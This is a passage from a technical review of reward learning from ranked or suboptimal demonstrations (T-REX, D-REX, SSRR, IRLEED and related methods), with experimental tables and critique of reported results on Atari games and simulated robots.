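For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 trajectories, again from saved copies of a PPO agent. They hid the on-screen score and number of lives so that the reward network could not use them. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test in which crowd workers ranked the same trajectories.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Pairs the crowd ranked correctly | T-REX, crowd ranking |
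|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

Given the true ranking of the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Each result comes from the best of three training runs, chosen by the true score, so the results are somewhat better than a user without access to that score could expect.

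In five of the games, the learned reward also predicted the scores of trajectories that were much better than any it was trained on. In Space Invaders, for example, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

In Q*bert, the learned reward was a poor predictor of the score, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which never happened in the demonstrations. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned what the player wants. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner. Brown and colleagues attribute the score of zero in Hero to the complexity of the game, in which the player must navigate a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and killing enemies.

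T-REX also learned from 12 recordings of human novices per game, ranked by true score. It beat the best novice in Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best novice in the maze games Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600).

Comparing T-REX with an earlier method by Ibarz and colleagues gives some idea of how much the ranking helps. The earlier method used four to seven demonstrations per game, which scored on average 38 times as much as those given to T-REX, and it requested 3,400 comparisons during training. T-REX used at most 66 comparisons and scored higher in three of the seven games on which both were tested. The earlier method scored much higher in others, including Hero, where it scored 35,000.

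### When the ranking contains mistakes

Brown and colleagues tested the effect of ranking mistakes by repeatedly swapping neighbours in a ranking of the nine worst Hopper trajectories. T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs, or about five of the 36 pairs that nine trajectories form. These swaps mostly misorder trajectories of similar quality, which is probably the least harmful kind of mistake.

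The crowd workers made more mistakes. They watched two videos side by side and chose the better performance. Brown and colleagues collected six votes per pair, used the majority and dropped pairs with a tie or a majority of "not sure" votes. They report that the resulting labels were between 63% and 88% accurate, although their own figure for Enduro is 58.6%. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

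The error rate alone does not predict where T-REX fails. In Beam Rider, 37% of the labels were wrong and the policy did slightly better than with the true ranking. In Pong, only 20% were wrong, but the policy's score dropped from −2 to −13, well below the best demonstration. Performance presumably also depends on which pairs people get wrong and whether their mistakes share a cause that the network can learn.

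### Random trajectories against optimal ones

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) compared equal numbers of good and bad trajectories, a comparison that was not possible in the robot tests. Its method, Bayesian REX, uses the same ranking formula as T-REX but draws a large sample of reward functions instead of finding a single one. Reward functions that explain the ranking well appear more often in the sample.

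They tested it on 100 random 6×6 grids. The reward was a weighted sum of four features, and no return could exceed 10. The good trajectories were optimal, and the bad ones were random walks, which they ranked by true return. They compared it with Bayesian IRL, which does not use a ranking and assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. The table shows how much less return the final policy earned than the best possible policy.

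| Method and data | 2 trajectories | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal trajectories | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random walks | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, random walks | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal trajectories ranked above random walks | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

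Ranked random walks were as useful as the same number of optimal demonstrations when there were at least ten trajectories, but much worse when there were fewer. Two trajectories provide only one comparison, and five provide ten. Ten trajectories provide 45 comparisons for learning only four weights.

The third row shows how much of this depends on the ranking. Bayesian IRL assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator (β = 50), but the true β for a random walk is 0. With this wrong model, 30 trajectories were hardly better than two. A variant of the method that used labels for good and bad walks had a lower loss with 20 trajectories, but the loss was still 0.84 at best.

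In the last row, the experimenters ranked every optimal trajectory above every random walk without judging any of them individually. The loss stopped improving at 0.034. Such comparisons show what separates excellent from aimless behaviour, but not which of two middling walks is better.

So a reliable ranking can make up for demonstrations that show no skill at all, at least in a small world with a simple reward. The ranking in this experiment was perfect, but in practice somebody has to provide it. Judging a walk is often easier than walking well, but the crowd's results in Enduro show that people can also judge poorly.

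### Policies that the reward overrates

Brown, Coleman and colleagues also used Bayesian REX to look for behaviour that scores too highly under the learned reward. In Beam Rider, the predicted return was 102.5 for a policy that did nothing and 57.6 for a trained policy that scored about 2,590 points in the game. Better players had survived longer in the demonstrations, so the learned reward functions tended to give a small reward for every moment of play. The idle policy scored no points but survived for almost 100,000 steps, until the emulator timed out.

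The idle policy could be detected because its return varied widely across the sampled reward functions. In the worst 5% of them, its return was −1,557 or lower, while the corresponding threshold for the trained policy was 31.5. This check is not always reliable. In Breakout, an idle policy that never released the ball passed with a threshold of 1.0, while an excellent policy that scored 401 points appeared very risky, with a threshold of −370. The demonstrations had never scored above 32, so they contained no evidence about play at the excellent policy's level.

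Adding two well-chosen trajectories fixed both errors in Breakout, which two more ordinary demonstrations probably would not have done. The experimenters ranked one game by the idle policy below all 12 demonstrations and one game by the excellent policy above them. The predicted return of the idle policy fell from 41 to −5, and the threshold for the excellent policy rose from −370 to 289.

### More pairs, same wrong reward

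In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when only the number of trajectories grows. They generated trajectories by making an expert policy act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, so every dataset had the same broad mix of quality. They compared all pairs from sets of 40, 120 or 324 trajectories, which gives 780, 7,140 or 52,326 pairs respectively. The accuracy column shows results for the largest dataset, on pairs the network had not seen. The other columns show how often the trained policy succeeded.

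| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, 780 pairs | Success, 7,140 pairs | Success, 52,326 pairs | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 99.7% | 40% | 65% | 33% | 86% |

More data helped a great deal with feeding but very little with reaching and scratching. In all three tasks, the reward learned from the largest dataset gave a higher score to the poor policy trained with it than to a policy trained on the true reward, so the poor performance came from the learned reward rather than from the policy training.

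In nearly all the feeding trajectories, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned that moving the spoon backwards is good, which is true only until the spoon reaches the mouth. The trained robot moved it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. More trajectories from the same source would contain the same correlation. The reaching robot learned to spin its arm because fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the data.

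HalfCheetah, one of the robots on which T-REX did best, was the exception. With the largest dataset, the learned reward rated the better policy higher, and Tien and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the policy training. They suspect that the task is easy for reward learning because its reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. T-REX's results on HalfCheetah may therefore be weak evidence of how well it works on tasks with more complicated rewards.

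Giving the network better inputs sometimes improved performance when adding more data did not. Removing inputs unrelated to the true reward greatly improved performance on the reaching task. Performance on the scratching task rose sharply once the inputs indicated whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

Their tests also suggest that the 15% tolerance is optimistic. A simulated judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 mislabelled less than 3% of pairs, but policies still got much worse. The network's accuracy on new pairs stayed high. In one test with such a judge, a larger dataset led to a worse policy, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed.

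### Better behaviour, worse teaching

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the behaviour being compared. They studied a common setup in which an agent acts, a judge compares pairs of short segments of its behaviour, a reward network learns from the judge's answers, the agent trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. Researchers usually report this agent's final performance, but McKinney and colleagues froze the final reward and used it to train new agents from scratch.

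They ran this test on HalfCheetah with 2,000 comparisons by a simulated judge. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward. When the original agent trained longer, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

The comparisons from the longest runs came mostly from good behaviour, while those from the shortest covered the whole range. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that a network trained mostly on good behaviour never learns to tell very bad movement from slightly better movement. This would not affect the original agent, which is already past that stage, but every new agent starts there. In a small grid, however, training the original agent for longer did not make the new agents noticeably worse.

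A second grid, with two rooms joined by a doorway, shows another way the method can fail. The original agent stayed in the rewarding room, so the data contained little about the other room, and the network sometimes wrongly gave places there a high reward. Some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many headed for those places and earned close to nothing. Averaging five networks removed the problem because the networks rarely made the same error. Brown and colleagues had also averaged five networks in their robot tests.

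T-REX always trains a new policy on a frozen reward, so its results already include this kind of test. Its trajectories also range from very poor to mediocre, which covers the stages a new agent passes through. If McKinney and colleagues are right about the cause, the poor trajectories help the reward train a new agent, and replacing them with good ones could make the reward less effective.

A later test partly supports this. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a flawed reward written by a person and learn corrections from comparisons between a trajectory from the current policy and one from a separate reference policy. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring. When training ran much longer than it had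 during the corrections, performance improved in the pandemic simulation but got worse in the glucose one. The researchers recommend training a new policy for about as long as the policies used to learn the reward.

This is not a direct replication, because the written reward already contains much of the information the method needs. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced that reward with a random network in a grid task, the method no longer reached near-optimal performance. They also found that a reference policy that acted at random worked about as well as a sensible one, and they conclude that a reference policy's coverage of states and actions matters more than its performance.

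Data for real robots still consist mainly of good behaviour. According to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), the models that estimate robots' progress learn mostly from successful demonstrations and artificial failures, and larger versions of the same model do little better than smaller ones. VLAC-Cut, a model trained on recordings of failure and recovery, detects lost progress better than comparable single-camera models, but it still misses most cases in which a robot undoes something it had achieved.

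## Making the ranking by adding noise: D-REX and SSRR

T-REX needs trajectories of different quality and someone to rank them. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation (D-REX), which generates both the trajectories and their ranking from a few unranked demonstrations. D-REX trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, makes it progressively worse by adding random actions, and assumes that runs with less noise are better.

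### From one demonstration to thousands of comparisons

D-REX first trains a clone of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning, then runs it in the environment at several noise levels. At noise level η, the clone takes a random action with probability η and its usual action otherwise. D-REX labels each run as better than every run with more noise, and doesn't rank runs at the same level against each other. T-REX then learns a reward from these labels and trains a new policy on it.

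For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used 10 demonstrations, five noise levels and 20 runs per level. This gave them 100 trajectories and 4,000 labelled pairs, from which they cut 40,000 pairs of segments. For each simulated robot, they made 100 trajectories from a single demonstration of 1,000 steps.

Unlike T-REX, D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions and access to the environment to learn a reward. Its thousands of labels also add no new judgements about what the demonstrator wants, because they all follow from one assumption about noise.

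Suppose the demonstrator is the walker who goes around the rug. As the noise increases, her clone strays onto the rug more often and takes longer to reach the desk, so a reward that penalises the rug and delay fits the ranking. A feature that is equally common at every noise level, such as the view of the ceiling, does not help explain the ranking, so it can be left out of the reward.

### How much room the demonstrator leaves

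Brown and colleagues prove that the learned policy outperforms the demonstrator on average if

J(π*|R*) − J(D|R*) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

J(π|R) is the expected return of policy π under reward R, with discount factor γ. R* is the true reward, π* is the best policy for it, and J(D|R*) is the average return of the demonstrations D, so the left side is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features of each state, and the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1. ‖ε‖∞ is the largest difference between the learned and true rewards in any state. ε_Φ is the largest difference, for any feature, between its expected discounted total under π* and under the learned policy.

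The right side is an upper bound on the learned policy's gap, so the learner beats the demonstrator if the demonstrator's gap is larger than this bound.

Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that γ = 0.9, the best policy returns 8 and the demonstrator averages 5, so the gap between them is 3. If ε_Φ is 0.5 and the learned reward is off by at most 0.1 in any state, the right side is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the learner is guaranteed to do better than the demonstrator. If the demonstrator averages 6, the gap is only 2 and the guarantee no longer applies, although the learner may still do better.

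A demonstrator who averages 1 has a gap of 7, so the guarantee holds even if the largest error in the reward is 0.3. But a worse demonstrator may also make the reward harder to learn. Her clone takes fewer good actions, so noise degrades it less and the ranking is less reliable. She may also never reach the states that matter most. If the largest error rises to 0.35, the right side becomes 7.5, which is more than the gap, and the guarantee no longer holds.

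The theorem does not establish how the reward error depends on the demonstrator, or that adding noise keeps that error small. Nobody can check the condition beforehand, because both terms on its right-hand side depend on the true reward.

### What a ranking rules out

A ranking can narrow down the reward more than a flawless demonstration does. Suppose three actions lead to three states and the demonstrator always picks the best one. A reward that treats the other two states as equal explains her behaviour perfectly, even if one is far worse than the other. A ranking of all three states rules out that reward.

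Brown and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that are weighted sums of features. A complete ranking adds one constraint for each pair of the other policies to those that the best policy provides, so the set of weights that satisfy them all can only stay the same or shrink.

The D-REX paper also calculates that log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) random comparisons are enough to eliminate x% of the wrong weights, or 7 comparisons for 99%. This is too optimistic, because it assumes that each comparison eliminates half of the wrong weights that remain. Weights close to the true ones rank almost every pair the same way as the true ones, so eliminating them takes many more comparisons. With two features and comparisons in random directions, an average of 1/(k + 1) of the possible weights remain after k comparisons, so eliminating 99% takes about 99 comparisons (this report's own calculation). D-REX's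 comparisons are probably less informative than random ones, since they all come from one clone and many contrast the same kinds of behaviour.

### Robots and games

The demonstrators were PPO agents that Brown and colleagues had partly trained on the true reward. They chose agents that were clearly better than random play but well short of fully trained. The table gives average returns, except in the column for the best demonstration. The D-REX figures come from the best of three training runs, as judged by the true reward. For the last column, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on a constant reward of 1 per step.

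| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 35 | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 86 | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
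| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. But in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so did the agent rewarded only for staying in the game, which makes those results weak evidence that D-REX learned what the player wanted. D-REX also exploited a loophole in Q*bert, as T-REX had. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because a player can prolong those games by doing nothing, and the agent rewarded only for staying in the game scored 0 and 1. On Hopper, the imitation method GAIL reached 2,700 without any ranking.

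The experimenters also used some knowledge of the games, adding a few trajectories in which the player did nothing and ranking them last. Without these, the learned reward function often rewarded the player just for surviving, as in the Bayesian REX tests, and the trained policy sometimes stayed at the start screen.

### SSRR: fitting a curve to the damage

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and not their size. They consider three trajectories with increasing noise and predicted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the ranking loss is lowest at

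r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2,

whatever the noise levels are. A run with 1% noise would therefore get a return halfway between a clean run and a random one, just like a run with 50% noise. The theorem exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it treats each return as freely adjustable. A neural network assigns rewards to states, and a run with 1% noise visits nearly the same states as a clean run.

To see how noise really affects performance, Chen and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks and then added noise. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well:

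σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

The return drops by about c towards a floor of y₀. The noise level x₀ marks the middle of the drop, and k sets its steepness (k is negative for a falling curve). On average, the curve explained 99.6% of the variance in returns, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption. The Atari evidence is weak because Chen and colleagues used only five noise levels there, and a curve with four parameters can fit almost any five steadily falling points. The robot tests used 20 levels.

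Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), starts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL works like GAIL, except that its classifier also provides a provisional reward function. SSRR then

1. runs the AIRL policy at many noise levels and adds up the provisional reward for each run;
2. fits the curve to these totals;
3. trains a new reward network so that its predicted return for each run is close to the curve's value at that noise level.

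The third step minimises the average of

(R̂(τ) − σ(η))²,

where R̂(τ) is the new network's predicted return for a run τ with noise level η. The curve smooths out errors in the provisional reward, because runs with the same noise level all have the same target. The provisional reward is least reliable for behaviour unlike the AIRL policy's own, so Chen and colleagues also added noise to that policy during training. They call this version Noisy-AIRL.

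They compared SSRR with D-REX on three robot tasks and gave both methods the same noisy trajectories. The table shows the correlation between the learned and true rewards, averaged over five sets of trajectories for each source.

| Source of the noisy trajectories | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
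| AIRL | SSRR | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| AIRL | D-REX | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Clone | SSRR | 0.88 | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| Clone | D-REX | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0.62 |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as a correlation of about 0.95 for SSRR and 0.75 for earlier work. The second figure overstates D-REX's performance. It matches the average of D-REX's results when HalfCheetah and Ant use cloned data but Hopper uses AIRL data. With cloned data for all three, as in the original method, the average is 0.48.

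The two methods were about equally accurate when both used cloned data, so the curve alone did not help much there. With Noisy-AIRL data, the curve made little difference on HalfCheetah and Hopper but a very large difference on Ant.

Both methods failed on Hopper with cloned data. Chen and colleagues had switched off the rule that ends a run once the robot is in an unhealthy state. They explain that with the rule on, even a constant reward correlates almost perfectly with the true one, because longer runs earn more. Some of D-REX's earlier success on Hopper may have come from this link between run length and reward.

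For the final test, they trained policies on the learned rewards.

| Task | Demonstrations | Average demonstration | D-REX policy | SSRR policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

SSRR's policies earned about three times as much reward as the demonstrators and 76% to 110% more than D-REX's. For each method, Chen and colleagues used the one of five learned rewards that correlated best with the true reward, so these results are also somewhat optimistic.

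They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis by guiding it through five mediocre strokes. The robot's returns were on average 32% faster than the demonstrated ones, but this counts only successful strokes, and the robot missed about a quarter of the time.

### When noise does not make behaviour worse

Both methods assume that the starting policy gets worse as noise increases. Brown and colleagues checked this by plotting the clone's return against the noise level, and it fell almost steadily in all nine tasks. But they had chosen demonstrators that were clearly better than random, so the return had room to fall. Chen and colleagues measured their curves on fully trained agents, whose return could fall even further.

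Brown and colleagues' own analysis suggests when the assumption fails. They suppose that the clone picks the best of |A| actions with the same probability in every state, written here as q. With noise η, the probability of a worse action is

(1 − q)(1 − η) + η(|A| − 1)/|A|.

This goes from 1 − q without noise to 1 − 1/|A| with pure noise, so noise makes the clone worse only if q is above 1/|A|, meaning the clone does better than chance. The last step is this report's own inference. Brown and colleagues assume many actions, which makes chance performance almost zero. They also prove an upper limit on the clone's losses that rises with the noise, but this does not show that the losses themselves rise.

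The next table applies the formula to runs of 100 steps with four actions, so an action chosen at random is the best one 25% of the time. It compares runs at 25% noise with runs at 50% noise and counts a pair as wrongly ranked if the noisier run contains more best actions. A tie counts as half an error. The calculations are the author's own.

| How often the clone picks the best action | Best actions at 25% noise | Best actions at 50% noise | Pairs ranked wrongly |
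|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58.8 | 47.5 | 5% |
| 30% | 28.8 | 27.5 | 42% |
| 20% | 21.3 | 22.5 | 58% |

In Brown and colleagues' earlier tests on Hopper, T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong pairs. The 70% clone is well within that limit and the 30% clone far outside it. More data can help the 30% clone, because its ranking errors are random. If D-REX ran it about 70 times at each noise level, the two averages would be in the right order 95% of the time, and extra runs are easy to get in a simulator. For the 20% clone, extra runs only make the wrong order more certain.

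Noise can help even a clone that is no worse than chance. In most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues found that a clone without any noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, it might never release a new ball after losing one. They therefore set the lowest noise level to 2%.

A clone trained on good demonstrations can also perform very poorly. *SPLASH!* (2025) recorded 50 games of capture-the-flag between a human-controlled team of simulated boats and a scripted opponent, and the human won 47. It then trained two clones on those games. The first copied low-level steering commands and won 2 of 100 games. The second chose among ready-made manoeuvres such as "attack" and "guard", and won 99 of 100. Adding noise could hardly have made the first clone worse, so ranking its games by noise level would have been close to meaningless.

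Even with the better clone, D-REX learned a reward that tracked the state of the game poorly. One likely reason is that D-REX keeps T-REX's rule for timing segments, which assumes that play makes progress. If a team loses both games, D-REX can label the end of one, when the team is already behind, as better than the start of the other. SPLASH compares whole games and drops any pair whose label contradicts the score or the result. This removes some wrong labels, but someone has to supply a way to score the game.

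Systematic mistakes cause a different problem. They can make the learned reward wrong even when the ranking is correct. Suppose the walker always cuts across the rug because the room is dark, and her clone does the same. As noise increases, the clone wanders off the rug and often fails to reach the desk, so its return falls and the ranking is correct. But the less noisy runs also spend more time on the rug, so a reward for standing on the rug can fit the ranking about as well as a reward for reaching the desk. A policy trained on a mixture of the two rewards may keep crossing the rug.

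SSRR is unlikely to detect this mistake. Its curve shows how noise affects the provisional reward, which AIRL has trained to be high for whatever the demonstrator does. If she always crosses the rug, stepping off it tends to lower the provisional reward, even when it raises the true one. If her behaviour is close to random, noise barely changes it, so the curve is nearly flat and provides almost no information for step 3.

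Kim and colleagues construct a case in which minimizing the ranking loss on correct comparisons rewards the wrong action. Only the first of three actions has any true reward. One demonstrator always takes it, two others nearly always take the second action, and a fourth always takes the third. The training comparisons rank each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. If rewards cannot be negative and must sum to 1, the loss is lowest when the second action gets all the reward, because that action accounts for two of the three comparisons. The example depends on leaving out the comparisons between the first demonstrator and the two who prefer the second action. Adding them restores the right answer (the author's own check), and D-REX would normally include such pairs, since it compares runs across noise levels.

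*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), an extension of SSRR, points out that the harm from a random action depends on where it happens, and that noise may not reproduce every kind of poor performance. It instead trains several imitators, weakened to different degrees by fewer demonstrations, a smaller network or sparser connections. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) model each person's demonstrations as a mixture of optimal behaviour and a second, unknown policy, which can have consistent bad habits. Their method doesn't require artificially worsened behaviour, but it needs several demonstrators who differ in skill to separate the two policies.

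## Combining demonstrators of different skill

D-REX and SSRR both begin by imitating one demonstrator, but many datasets contain demonstrations from several people of different skill. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL treats them all as one person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) shows that, given the same number of trajectories from each person, this method learns a policy whose return equals the group's average, so below-average demonstrators lower the policy's return.

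A program can learn the reward better if it accounts for differences in the demonstrators' skill. It can estimate each person's skill from the same demonstrations it uses to learn the reward. Alternatively, someone can set an upper limit on each person's suboptimality gap, and the program keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every limit.

### Estimating skill and reward together

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, models each demonstrator with a separate bias bᵢ and rationality coefficient βᵢ. The bias is the difference between the reward she acts on and the true reward r, so she follows the Boltzmann model with r + bᵢ in place of r. For example, a walker who underestimates the damage to the rug has a bias, while one who knows the damage but wanders about has a low βᵢ.

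IRLEED searches for the shared reward, the biases and the coefficients that together make everyone's demonstrations most likely. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each update uses gᵢ, the feature totals in person i's demonstrations minus the totals the current model predicts for that person.

| Quantity | Direction of the update |
|---|---|
| Shared weights w | Σ βᵢ·gᵢ, summed over everyone |
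| Her bias bᵢ | βᵢ·gᵢ |
| Her coefficient βᵢ | (w + bᵢ)·gᵢ |

People with a high β therefore influence the shared weights most. A person's β rises when she does better than the model predicted, judged by the standards she appears to hold, and falls when she does worse.

### What keeps skill and reward apart

The program can't separate the shared reward from the biases using the demonstrations alone, because only the sum r + bᵢ affects what person i does. Suppose three walkers act as if the rug carried penalties of 2, 4 and 6 (the example is the author's own). A shared penalty of 4 with biases of −2, 0 and 2 fits their behaviour perfectly, and so does a shared penalty of zero with biases of 2, 4 and 6. In the second case, the program has learned nothing that the walkers have in common. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of many that maximise the likelihood,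 and they do not guarantee that IRLEED finds it.

The program discourages such solutions by penalising the squared size of the biases. In the example, the squares sum to 8 for a shared penalty of 4 and to 56 for a shared penalty of zero, so the program selects 4, the average. This is a good estimate if people's biases are independent and cancel out, and it improves with more people. It is too low if all three walkers underestimate the damage because they walk in the same dark room.

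The penalty does not fix the scale of the reward either, and it favours small rewards and biases paired with a high β. The training schedule also helps keep the estimates separate. Beliaev and Pedarsani updated the biases and coefficients in their gridworld only after the shared reward had settled, and in their larger tests they trained the bias networks at a tenth of the normal learning rate.

### Simulated demonstrators and human players

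The gridworld tests used five simulated demonstrators with 40 trajectories each, in 121 combinations of bias and randomness. On average, IRLEED's policy performed 30.3% better than maximum-entropy IRL's. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators acted consistently on badly biased rewards, a behavior that a model with only a β for each demonstrator can't describe.

Beliaev and Pedarsani then used two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, to compare IRLEED with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), the IRL method it extends. Each task had three simulated demonstrators. The table gives average returns as a fraction of the best demonstrator's return.

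| Task and demonstrators | Average demonstrator | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, biased and random | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Cartpole, biased only | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Lunar Lander, biased and random | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Lunar Lander, biased only | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in every row without a ranking. But Beliaev and Pedarsani generated these demonstrators with nearly the same formula that IRLEED assumes, adding a random bias to the value of each action. The results therefore show how well IRLEED can perform when its behaviour model is right. An earlier section described how much harm a wrong model can do.

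The test with human data combined recordings of skilled players of two Atari games with recordings of a trained program.

| Average score | Space Invaders | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|
| Program's demonstrations | 1,285 | 14,760 |
| Human demonstrations | 1,801 | 17,340 |
| IQ, program's data only | 754 | 8,092 |
| IQ, both | 755 | 8,182 |
| IRLEED, program's data only | 768 | 8,049 |
| IRLEED, both | 910 | 9,336 |

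Adding the human data raised IRLEED's score by 16% to 18% and hardly changed IQ's. This tested a difference in recording rather than skill, because the humans were the better players but their recordings came from web browsers, with different colours and frame rates from the learner's game. IRLEED scored only 123 and 1,087 when trained on the human data alone. The method apparently treated the recording difference as a difference between demonstrators, which is useful. All the learned policies still scored well below both groups of demonstrators.

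With the simulated robot Hopper, the three sources differed in skill, with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED did better than IQ on the mixture, but worse than it did on the expert's data alone. Someone who knew which source was the expert would have done better to use only that source's data.

*Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) applies the same division into shared and personal rewards to SSRR. Its method, REPRESENT, fits a separate noise curve for each demonstrator, then trains one shared reward network alongside a personal one for each demonstrator. On Hopper, with two demonstrators using different strategies, SSRR's learned reward had a correlation with the true reward of 0.93 and 0.92 when trained on each demonstrator's data separately, but only 0.58 when trained on both sets together. REPRESENT's shared reward reached 0.95 on the combined data. Adding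 data from a mixed group can therefore make the learned reward worse if the method doesn't account for differences between demonstrators.

REPRESENT also penalises large personal rewards, but it is less clear how much this helps. Without the penalty, the policy trained on the shared reward earned slightly more on Hopper (1,785 against 1,692), while the policies trained on each demonstrator's full reward earned less. Adding a third strategy on HalfCheetah lowered the return of the shared-reward policy from 3,540 to 2,901. In a small test with human data, the experimenters used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot arm and move a kettle. The shared reward led to a return of −106, compared with −123 and −174 for their two sets of demonstrations.

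### Adding poor demonstrators to an optimal one

Researchers can avoid modeling how people make mistakes by using a feasible reward set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) starts with one optimal expert and adds others whose suboptimality gaps have known limits.

In the rug example, adding a suboptimal demonstrator lets the learner limit how much better the detour can be than the straight route (the numbers here are invented for illustration). Suppose the learner knows everything about the reward except the penalty c for crossing the rug. The detour returns 4 and the straight route returns 6 − c. An optimal walker always takes the detour, which shows that c is at least 2 but sets no upper limit. A second walker always takes the straight route, and someone who knows her says that her return is at most 3 below the optimum. The straight route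 returns c − 2 less than the detour, so c is at most 5.

In general, Poiani and colleagues keep a reward function if the optimal expert's policy is optimal under it and, for every other expert i,

V(optimal expert, s) − V(expert i, s) ≤ ξᵢ

in every state s, where V is the expected discounted return from that state and ξᵢ is the declared limit. An expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds nothing. She helps only by taking actions that the optimal expert never takes, and she has to take them often enough. If she takes such an action with probability p in some state, her limit shows only that the action is worse than the best one by at most ξᵢ/p. With a limit of 0.5 and an action that she takes one time in ten, the action could still cost 5.

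The later version of *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Poiani, Curti and colleagues, plots the remaining rewards for a choice between two actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Limiting the sub-optimal expert's shortfall to 0.5 removes a quarter of the rewards that the optimal expert leaves open (the author's arithmetic). The paper also allows for knowing that someone falls short by at least a certain amount. For instance, if the second walker loses at least 1 by crossing the rug, c must be at least 3.

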